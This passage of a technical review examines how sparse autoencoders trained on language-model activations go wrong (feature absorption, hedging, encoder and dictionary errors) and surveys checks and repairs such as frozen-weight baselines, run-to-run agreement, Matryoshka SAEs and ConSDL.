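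SAE errors may still be systematic rather than random. Missing features, wrong codes and hedged decoder columns would all put the residual in directions where activations vary a lot. The better baselines do the same, so the experiment can't distinguish these errors from random ones.

End-to-end SAEs give another reason not to read too much into a residual's effect on the model's predictions. They are trained to preserve those predictions by minimizing the KL divergence that their reconstructions cause, and one version is also trained to match the activations of later layers. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving activations along the error directions of these SAEs had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which KL rose sharply. The typical distance between two activations at that layer is about 82. So an end-to-end SAE can have a large residual that hardly affects the predictions,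 because training moved the error to where the later layers are insensitive.

### Sensitivity to individual decoder columns

If an SAE's decoder columns are close to the directions that later layers read, the model should respond to them differently from other directions. Lee and Heimersheim tested this by adding decoder columns to activations, using latents that did not fire anywhere in the text. For every type of SAE, the columns had a larger average effect than fully random directions. The comparison with the covariance-matched baseline depended on the type of SAE and its L0, and columns from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects.

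A larger effect does not show that a column is better, though. In toy models, columns mix correlated features when L0 is below the true value. A mixture of features that often occur together should lie in a direction where activations vary a lot, so dictionary errors could cause some of the extra sensitivity at low L0. This is an inference that Lee and Heimersheim did not test.

Newer experiments have produced results that at first seem contradictory. *Finding features in Transformers* (March 2026) compared SAE columns with contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations on two kinds of text, such as English and Mandarin or Python and Haskell. It found that in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, the contrastive directions produced a strong response, while SAE columns and random directions needed much larger changes to do so.

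*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) asks a narrower question: is the model more sensitive to each of two directions than to mixtures of them? For each pair, the researchers rotated activations towards the first direction, the second, and various combinations, and recorded how far they could go before a later layer's activation changed by a set amount. They then fitted the equation

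(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

where a and b are the components of the change along the two directions, and A and B are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If p = 2, a mixture is as effective as a pure direction, once the two scales are taken into account. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger change, as one would expect if the model had a separate threshold for each direction.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
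|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE decoder columns | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Found by maximizing the model's response | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Differences of random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The last three rows are baselines. One of them has the same covariance as real activations, so the uneven spread that undermined Gurnee's comparison cannot easily explain this result. The two 2026 studies are also compatible, because the exponent p does not measure how large a change each direction needs by itself. A column can therefore be relatively weak and still have more effect than its mixtures.

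The difference from 2 is statistically clear but small in practice. For two equally sensitive directions, p = 2.28 means that an even mixture needs to be only about 4% larger than a pure change to have the same effect. If the equation also held for 100 directions at once, a change spread evenly over all of them would have to be 33% larger. That would be a meaningful difference, but the experiments tested only pairs.

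The SAE result also comes from the 33 most active latents of one SAE at layer 2, which are probably among its best-learned columns. In a toy model with known features, rotating directions away from the features brought p down towards 2, so a value above 2 suggests that a column is at least roughly right. But a high p is not sufficient evidence, because a search for the directions with the highest p in the same study found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

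Decoder columns that look correct may still not add up to a realistic activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by adding up SAE latents. These came close to real activations in one test of sensitivity when the number of latents and the cosine similarities between them were realistic, but they lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. The columns may be slightly wrong, the combinations of strengths may be unnatural, or real activations may contain something that a sum of latents leaves out.

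In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim raises the more basic worry that an SAE may learn a direction because a concept is common in its training text, even if the model has no feature for that concept. For example, an SAE trained on Wikipedia might find features for Wikipedia's citation style in a model that was never trained on it. Such a dictionary could describe the activations well, but the true dictionary D in the identity would not be the set of directions that later layers read. Sensitivity to a residual would then be weak evidence of errors relative to D.

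### Splitting the residual into linear and nonlinear parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took another approach and asked how much of the residual they could predict. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On about 150,000 activations, they fitted the linear map B that best predicts the residual from the activation, then tested it on another 97,000:

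linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x') − Bx

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE. The residual's squared length was easier to predict, and in most SAEs a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

If an SAE is missing a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, the residual is the activation's component along that direction, which is easy to predict because it is a linear function of x. Wider SAEs have columns for more features, so the linear part should shrink with width. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that it did, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. This was true even for individual tokens. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly with width.

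They used these trends to divide the unexplained variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into three parts. As SAE width increases, the total unexplained variance falls and levels off above zero. The part above that final level is due to absent features, which a wide enough SAE would learn. The nonlinear error stays roughly constant across widths, at a value below the final level. The difference between the two is linear error that more latents would not remove. The estimate of absent features therefore depends on the trends continuing beyond the widths they tested.

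To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation contains a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. The residual then consists of absent features, the dense part, and what they call introduced error:

introduced error = D'z' − Dz, for features that have a latent

This equals the sum of the identity's two terms, up to sign. Introduced error includes both wrong codes from the encoder and wrong columns in the decoder, so splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts does not separate encoder errors from decoder errors.

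They suggest that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. To check this, they passed an SAE's reconstructions back through the same SAE, so that the features were known. They added random noise to the input to imitate the dense part and to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, and each correlated only weakly with the other kind of noise. But random noise added to the output cannot be predicted from x, whereas real encoder and dictionary errors depend on x. The check therefore assumes that introduced error is nonlinear, which is the point in doubt.

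A linear map can predict much or all of the residual even when no feature is missing. If an encoder returns every strength at 90% of its true value, the residual is 0.1x, which is linear in the input x even though the encoder causes all of the error. For the column tilted by 20 degrees, suppose the inputs contain neither feature, the first only, the second only, or both, equally often. The residual is nonzero only when the first feature appears alone, yet a linear map with an offset predicts two thirds of its variance.

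Overall shrinkage is not the main source of the linear error in the Gemma SAEs. Their reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. If the predicted error came entirely from overall shrinkage, the cosine would be close to 1.

Engels and colleagues also trained one new SAE on the linear error of an original SAE and another on its nonlinear error. The two errors were about the same size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, according to an automated test. Both results fit the claim that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that the original SAE failed to learn, though the differences are modest.

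Leaving out the nonlinear error still reduces the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the residual back to the reconstruction, it restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. Mendel's threshold picture predicts that restoring the nonlinear error would help less if it were mostly noise from randomly tilted columns. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the comparison did not include a random baseline.

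### What per-sample inference changed

To separate the encoder's contribution, Engels and colleagues then froze the decoders of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, allowing each input as many active latents as the encoder had used. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part fell only slightly, a reduction they call "encoder error".

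That label covers much less than "encoder error" usually does. It excludes every error that a linear map can predict, and Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage. It also excludes wrong codes that fit tilted or absorbing decoder columns, as does any test that freezes the decoder.

The result suggests that replacing only the encoder would improve these SAEs little, as in the synthetic experiments with a poor dictionary. It does not show that the codes are nearly right. The remaining nonlinear error could come from wrong dictionary columns, from parts of the activation that are not sparse sums of features, or from a solver that did not find the best code.

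In a last experiment, Engels and colleagues tested how well the reconstructions of neighbouring SAEs predict the nonlinear error at layer 20. The activation at that layer is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron, and public SAEs also exist for these. Linear maps from their reconstructions explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. A linear map from layer 20's own reconstruction explained 50%, but Engels and colleagues caution that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

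## Checking an SAE when the true features are unknown

When the true features are unknown, researchers can compare a trained SAE with other SAEs, such as one with random weights, one from a second training run, a slightly wider one, or ones with a different L0. Each comparison detects some encoder or decoder errors but misses others.

### How much variance wrong features can explain

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used synthetic data to test whether an SAE must learn the true features to reconstruct activations well. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

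When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. Yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any column of the BatchTopK SAE, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second dataset, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

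A rough calculation shows that even wrong columns can reconstruct most of a vector if there are enough to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the best match among 3,200 random columns typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time with the best match for what remains, removes more than 90%. A one-pass encoder can't choose latents this well, so it would reconstruct less.

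The 7% to 9% figure makes the second result look worse than it is. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If TopK recovered roughly those features, it missed little of what usually appears in an activation. This objection doesn't apply to the first dataset, where every feature was equally common.

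The data were also unusually hard to decompose. By the compressed-sensing estimate K log(N/K), which ignores constant factors, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 102 dimensions, and the data had 100. In Choi and colleagues' easiest setting, the estimate is 236 and the data had 768 dimensions. Both ReLU and TopK SAEs learned columns in that setting with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true features. The low recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, but they show that explained variance alone is not enough to establish that the columns are correct.

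### SAEs with random parts

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues propose three baselines. Each is an SAE trained in the usual way, except that one half is random or nearly so:

- The frozen-decoder baseline has random decoder columns that never change. Only the encoder and biases learn.
- The frozen-encoder baseline has random encoder rows that never change. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
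- The soft-frozen baseline lets each decoder column move, but keeps its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The encoder is free.

If a baseline that restricts the encoder or decoder does as well as the full SAE on some metric, a good score on that metric is not evidence that training found the right weights for the restricted part.

The evaluation used three metrics besides explained variance. In automated interpretability, one copy of a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another copy uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the one or five most relevant latents classify a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing transfers latent activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to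 Japan, without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
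| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't be used to confirm that features are meaningful. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

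Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but no single baseline does well on all metrics. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the comparisons that showed no significant advantage are weak evidence of equality.

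Interpretability scores and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. The frozen-decoder SAE has a fully trained encoder, so it predictably does well on both. An interpretable latent may therefore have an almost arbitrary decoder column, which matters to anyone who wants to use feature directions. Both metrics were lower when the encoder was random instead, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability and probing accuracy falling to 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5.

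The soft-frozen baseline isn't fully random, because its decoder columns can still move toward features during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below 10^-315 of lying within the range of any column, but a column can represent much of a feature without reaching it. A column that starts perpendicular to a feature can move until their cosine is 0.6, whereas random directions in this space typically have cosines of about ±0.02. Even when the minimum cosine with its starting direction is raised from 0.8 to 0.95, the column can reach a cosine of 0.31 with the feature. Causal editing still scored 0.681 at that limit, but some of this could come from what the columns had learned.

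A metric can also give a failed SAE nearly the same score as a working one. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Close causal-editing scores on that model therefore mostly reflect the metric's limited ability to separate good SAEs from bad ones.

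The frozen variants of TopK were also competitive. Korznikov and colleagues infer from this that TopK's better recovery on synthetic data doesn't carry over to language models, but that doesn't follow. If these metrics can't distinguish right features from wrong ones, the trained TopK SAE may have found the right ones even though the frozen variants scored similarly.

After 5% of its training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder columns were still close to their random starting directions. Stopping training when the loss levels off could therefore produce a largely random dictionary.

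### Agreement between training runs

For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found similar disagreement across three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. A blog post from EleutherAI, their research group, reports about 53% overlap between two TopK SAEs. Overlap fell as SAEs became wider, and many of the unshared latents were interpretable.

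Unshared latents aren't necessarily wrong, because different runs may learn different features. Suppose a model has 437,000 equally useful features, and each run learns a random 131,000 of them. Two runs would then share only 30% of their latents, even if every column were exact. But if runs selected features at random like this, wider SAEs would overlap more, and EleutherAI found that they overlap less. More likely, every run learns the common features, and different runs learn different rare ones. A frequently firing latent with no counterpart in another run is therefore more suspicious than a rare one.

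In synthetic experiments using several training methods in 16 settings, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. They recommend agreement as a complementary measure for real models, but caution that it doesn't establish recovery by itself.

These correlations are less reassuring than they look. The settings ranged from very easy to very hard, and both agreement between runs and success tend to fall as the setting gets harder. More importantly, the synthetic features occurred independently of one another, so these data could not produce hedging or absorption, which are the errors that every run is most likely to repeat.

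An average over all latents can also mislead, because duplicate columns can inflate it, as they did in Choi and colleagues' CLIP runs, and because it hides how much latents differ. In the same study, only about 4,000 of the 12,288 latents in a ReLU SAE trained on CLIP activations had a cosine above 0.7 with their matches in other runs. A researcher who plans to use a particular direction should check the agreement for that latent.

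Most studies compare only decoder columns, though encoder rows can agree more or less than columns do. Suppose one run learns a parent and child feature correctly, and another learns the absorbing solution:

| Latent | Angle between the two runs' encoder rows | Angle between their decoder columns |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 45° | 0° |
| Child | 0° | 45° |

Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder row from d_1 to d_1 − d_2 and the child latent's decoder column from d_2 to d_1 + d_2. Neither the encoder nor the decoder is more stable in general, but a latent that matches in only one of them is a good candidate for an absorption test.

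Choi and colleagues also compared the codes from different runs. The gains they report for their own method imply that ordinary SAEs averaged a cosine of about 0.71 between decoder columns and a correlation of about 0.57 between code activations. These are different measures, so the lower number doesn't show that encoders are less stable than decoders.

### Adding latents to measure hedging

Two runs of the same width may lack a latent for the same feature and hedge in the same way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues detect hedging by adding latents to a trained SAE. If an existing column contains part of a missing feature and a new latent learns that feature, the old column should lose that part.

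They first train an SAE on 250 million tokens and make a copy with 64 additional latents, which start in random directions. They then train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. For each original latent i, let δ_i be its column in the extended SAE minus its column in the unextended one, with both scaled to length 1. The hedging degree is

h = (1/L) Σ (‖P_new δ_i‖ − ‖P_rand δ_i‖), summed over the L original latents

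where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new columns and P_rand onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. The second term is meant to remove the overlap that would arise by chance.

In the earlier one-latent example, the column was 13.3 degrees from the parent feature because it contained some of the child feature. If a new latent learns the child's direction exactly and the old column returns to the parent's direction, the first term is 0.23.

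Chanin and colleagues use decoder columns because absorption changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column. However, if the new latent absorbs the parent, the new latent's column lies halfway between the two features, and the first term falls from 0.23 to 0.14 for the same amount of hedging.

Among SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features that can occur separately. L0 and the choice of layer mattered less than width.

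Part of the decline in hedging degree with width could be an effect of averaging. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE with 128 latents 50% larger, but one with 65,536 only about 0.1% larger. Most of the original columns in the wider SAE may be unrelated to the features that the new latents learn. Hedging degree also rises with the number of added latents, up to about 250, so values are comparable only when the same number is added.

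The random correction has the same weakness as the random vectors in Gurnee's experiment. New columns and ordinary changes during training probably both tend towards the directions in which activations vary most, so the changes could overlap more with new columns than with random directions, even without hedging. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a fairer control. Until someone tries this, a small positive value is weak evidence of hedging.

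The method is more convincing for individual latents. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old column that lost the most of this direction belonged to a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This check identifies both the column that hedging probably changed and the feature it contained. Its main drawback is the extra training.

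### Using decoder overlap to choose L0

When L0 is too low, many columns contain parts of the same correlated features, so they overlap more. *Sparse but Wrong* measures this with the average absolute cosine over all pairs of columns:

c_dec = (2/(m(m − 1))) Σ |cos(d'_i, d'_j)|, summed over all pairs i < j

where m is the number of latents. The researchers train SAEs that differ only in L0 and look for the lowest value. In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This was still roughly the case when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions so that the true directions overlapped.

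They repeated this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with BatchTopK SAEs of 32,768 latents. On both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same L0. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values that included its minimum. The paper therefore recommends c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is probably too low on this evidence.

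The paper also reports decoder projections, the dot products between training activations and decoder columns. A column that represents one feature should have a projection near zero on most inputs, while one that mixes many features will more often have a large positive or negative projection. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the distribution of projections was wide at an L0 of 10, narrow at 200 and wide again at 2,000. At 750 it was even narrower around zero than at 200, but had a second hump at high values. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single L0 would suit every latent.

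Both measures can miss errors. Slight mixing of features hardly affects c_dec. Two columns that each contain a shared feature with a weight of 0.2 have a cosine of only 0.04. With a weight of 0.1, the cosine is 0.01, less than the typical 0.017 between random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. A frozen decoder of uniformly random directions would also have a low c_dec. The measure is useful for comparing trained SAEs that differ only in L0, but a low value alone is not evidence that the columns are correct.

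### An order for the checks

The list below starts with the cheaper checks and those that affect how to read the later ones.

1. Count the latents that never fire and the columns that nearly duplicate another. If there are many, exclude them from later averages.
2. Compare c_dec across several values of L0. If it rises sharply at the L0 in use, switch to an SAE with a higher L0 before checking anything else. If the curve is flat, use decoder projections and sparse probing to narrow the range.
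3. Freeze the decoder and replace the encoder's codes with per-sample ones at a similar L0. If reconstruction clearly improves, look at which latents changed on the inputs of interest. If it doesn't, the codes may still be fitting wrong columns, so go on to compare training runs.
4. Train a second SAE with different starting weights, and compare rows and columns for each latent of interest.
   - If neither matches, check how often the latent fires. A rare latent may represent a real feature that the other run missed.
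   - If only the columns match, look for inputs on which the latent should fire but doesn't.
   - If only the rows match, check whether the column contains a more general feature.
   - If both match, test for hedging, because both runs may have made the same error.
5. Add latents and continue training alongside an unextended copy. If an old column moves along a new one, find out what the new latent represents and whether it often occurs with the old latent's feature.
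6. Train the frozen baselines on the same data and compare them on every metric that supports the conclusion. Each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU. If a baseline scores about as well, don't use that metric as evidence for the half that the baseline restricted. Before relying on a gap, repeat it with several random seeds.
7. Test the latent on a concept with independent labels, as in the first-letter task, and remove the suspected component from its column to see whether the model's answer changes. If this contradicts agreement between runs or a good interpretability score, give it more weight, because the labels don't come from the SAE.

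## Choosing a repair and knowing its cost

The right repair depends on where the error is. If the dictionary is accurate, FISTA can replace the encoder, and the SAE doesn't need retraining. If the dictionary's columns are wrong, only more training can change them. The possible changes to training range from constraining the weights, which adds almost no training time, to solving for every code during training, which takes about ten times as long.

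### Tying the encoder to the decoder

An absorbing parent latent needs −d_2 in its encoder row but not in its decoder column. If the weights are tied, so that each row equals its column, the parent latent's pre-activation is 1 whether or not the child feature is present, and no threshold can separate the two cases. Tied weights therefore rule out full absorption in the toy model with a ReLU or JumpReLU.

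Tied weights don't rule out absorption in a TopK SAE. Suppose only one latent may fire, and the tied columns are d_1 for the parent latent and (d_1 + d_2)/√2 for the child latent. When the parent feature appears alone, the readings are 1 and 0.71, so the parent latent wins. When both features appear, the readings are 1 and 1.41, so the child latent wins and reconstructs both features exactly. Competition between the latents thus keeps the parent latent off when the child feature is present, as a negative component in the parent's encoder direction does when the weights are untied.

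Hedging also survives, because it changes the row and the column in the same way.

Tying also causes dictionary errors when features overlap. For the two features at 60 degrees, with any positive strengths and no biases or penalties, a tied SAE with unit columns reconstructs every mixture only if its columns are perpendicular. Either one column is right and the other is 30 degrees off, or both are off, for example by 15 degrees each. An untied SAE could avoid this error by keeping both columns right and tilting its encoder rows. The error from tying is small when features are nearly perpendicular.

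### Penalties on the decoder's geometry

Another approach is to discourage decoder columns from overlapping too much. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) of Nelson and colleagues does this with a penalty that pushes the decoder towards the restricted isometry property. The iSAE also allows negative activations.

Choi and colleagues compared a TopK-based iSAE with other designs. Across two vision and two language models, its decoder columns agreed slightly better between training runs than those of TopK SAEs (average cosine 0.77 against 0.73), but its codes agreed much less (correlation 0.43 against 0.69). Part of that gap in codes may come from how the comparison treats negative activations, because in a separate table for one CLIP setting, the iSAE's codes agreed more than TopK's (0.59 against 0.50).

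The synthetic results are less encouraging. With 3,072 equally common features, the iSAE's columns had an average cosine of 0.86 with the true directions, compared with 0.98 for TopK, and 440 of its latents never fired. With 6,144 features, the average cosine was 0.19 for the iSAE and 0.81 for TopK.

An absorbing pair of columns can look just like a correct pair for two overlapping features, so any such penalty strong enough to separate the absorbing pair would also push the correct pair away from the true feature directions. The penalty is safest against near-duplicate columns, which are rarely both correct.

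### Matryoshka SAEs and the balance between two errors

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it. This discourages absorption. If the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, it has to represent the fact that "short" starts with S without using the "short" latent, so the loss rises if the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on that word.

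But the small group is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. A two-latent example shows the exchange. The parent and child are perpendicular, both have strength 1 when present, and the child appears in 20% of the parent's inputs. The parent latent alone must reconstruct the input, in a loss with weight α, and both latents together must reconstruct it in a loss with weight 1. Ignoring shrinkage and taking the errors one at a time, the parent's column becomes d_1 + c·d_2, with

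c = 0.2α/(α + 0.8)

For absorption, add an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, and let the parent latent lose a share δ of its activation when the child is present. The inner loss rises by αδ², while the penalty falls as the child latent takes over. The lowest totals are:

| Weight α of the inner loss | Tilt of the parent's column (hedging) | Share of the parent's activation lost (absorption) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
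| 0.25 | 2.7° | 29% |
| 1 | 6.3° | 9% |
| 4 | 9.5° | 2% |

No weight removes both errors in this simplified model. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance them by giving the nested losses different weights, but a single weight is unlikely to suit every latent. If the child appeared in half of the parent's inputs instead of a fifth, the tilt at α = 1 would rise from 6 degrees to 18, while the absorption would stay at 9%.

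In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered feature directions less accurately than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. With 3,072 independent features, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and the true ones was 0.82 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.98 for BatchTopK. With 6,144 features, it was 0.35 and 0.76. The synthetic features had no hierarchy, so these tests could show the harm from nesting but not its benefit. On the four real models, agreement between runs was 0.53 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.68 for BatchTopK. Someone who cares mainly about general concepts being present whenever they should be may still find Matryoshka SAEs worthwhile.

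### More powerful encoders

If the encoder's single linear step is the limit, the obvious repair is to add another layer. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on GPT-2. With an MLP encoder, the median latent had an interpretability F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for a standard SAE. This F1 score measures how well a description of a latent predicts when it fires, combining precision and recall.

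The gain is large, but the result is early and only concerns activations, so the decoder columns could still be wrong. The MLP that Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained failed on new combinations of features, and others may too.

Adding a hidden layer to the encoder takes a modest amount of extra compute. With 768-entry activations and 12,288 latents, a linear encoder takes about 19 million operations per activation. An encoder with one hidden layer of 4,096 units would take about 107 million, and the per-sample method described below takes about 1,300 million.

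LISTA, a learned version of FISTA without the momentum, lies between an MLP and a solver. Each layer has the form of one iteration, with weights learned from data. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA needs 10 to 20 layers to reach roughly the quality that takes FISTA more than 100 iterations. In LISTA's general form, every layer has a matrix with one entry for each pair of latents. For 12,288 latents that is 151 million weights per layer, so this form quickly becomes impractical at the widths used for language models.

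### Picking latents one at a time

The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) has no separate encoder weights. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, it adds the latent that best matches the residual at each step, but it sets that latent's strength to its dot product with the residual and never revises it. Training updates the dictionary by backpropagating through these steps.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that the algorithm assigns the wrong strengths to overlapping features. For example, if two features 60 degrees apart have strengths 1 and 0.8, the algorithm picks the first and gives it 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, then gives the second 0.6. FISTA would converge to the correct strengths when λ is close to zero.

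On synthetic data with equally common features, MP-SAEs reached an average decoder cosine of 0.99 at both 3,072 and 6,144 features. When some features were much rarer than others (β = 0.7, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank^0.7), the cosine fell to 0.25 at both sizes. Yet two training runs still agreed with each other at 0.60 and 0.64. The runs shared mistakes even though the features were independent, so agreement between runs would have made these dictionaries look far better than they were.

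The results on real models are similarly uneven. Decoder columns had an average agreement of 0.82 between runs, one of the highest scores, but codes agreed at only 0.49, and about a quarter of the latents were duplicates or never fired.

### ConSDL: solving for the codes throughout training

Choi and colleagues' own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), drops the learned encoder altogether. It is the full version of the FISTA training whose two additions, refitting and the similarity penalty, changed agreement between runs so much on Pythia-160M. One training step works as follows:

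1. Start every code at zero and run FISTA on the current dictionary, typically for 30 iterations.
2. Keep the latents that FISTA activated and refit their strengths by gradient descent on the reconstruction error alone, without the L1 penalty. Strengths may not become negative, and no new latent may join.
3. For each active latent, find the most similar column among the others active on the same input. If their cosine s exceeds a margin μ, add a penalty that grows with (s − μ)².
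4. Hold the codes and the pairs fixed, update the decoder and its offset to reduce the reconstruction loss plus the similarity penalty, and scale each column back to length 1.

A complete refit would undo the shrinkage that tilts columns of fixed length, but in practice it may be far from complete. The refit's step size is one over the largest eigenvalue of D'ᵀD', and that eigenvalue is at least 16 when there are 16 times as many unit columns as dimensions. For an input with one active latent, each step then removes at most a sixteenth of the remaining shrinkage. Choi and colleagues used between 5 and 30 steps, depending on the experiment. Five steps, the number used in the timing tests, remove at most 28% of the shrinkage, and 30 steps remove at most 86%. These limits make it more plausible that some of the benefit credited to refitting comes from the smaller λ that it permits.

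On synthetic data the results are striking. The table gives the average cosine between learned and true columns:

| Features | β | ReLU | TopK | MP-SAE | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6,144 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
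| 6,144 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

Choi and colleagues report near-perfect recovery in all 16 settings, with up to 12,288 features. The codes were nearly as good as the columns, but at β = 1 more than 100 latents fired per input, even though inputs contained at most 60 features on average.

The advantage shrinks on real models. Across 36 configurations, ConSDL's agreement between runs averaged 0.84 for columns and 0.78 for codes. Choi and colleagues describe these as improvements of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six other designs, some of them weak. Against the strongest other design for each model and measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia-160M, agreement between codes was 0.77 for ConSDL and 0.76 for a plain ReLU SAE.

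The tuning also somewhat favoured ConSDL. Choi and colleagues chose its λ, within a range of acceptable L0, by the product of decoder agreement and the share of usable columns, so they tuned it on the quantity they then compared. They tuned the ReLU SAE the same way, but for the TopK designs they just set k to the target L0.

Larger ConSDL dictionaries also split concepts more finely. On CLIP, one ReLU latent fired broadly on beer-related objects, while ConSDL had separate latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. In ConSDL, 45% to 55% of the stable latents in the smallest dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the largest, compared with 12% to 37% in ReLU SAEs. This splitting gives more detail but is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single direction for "beer bottle".

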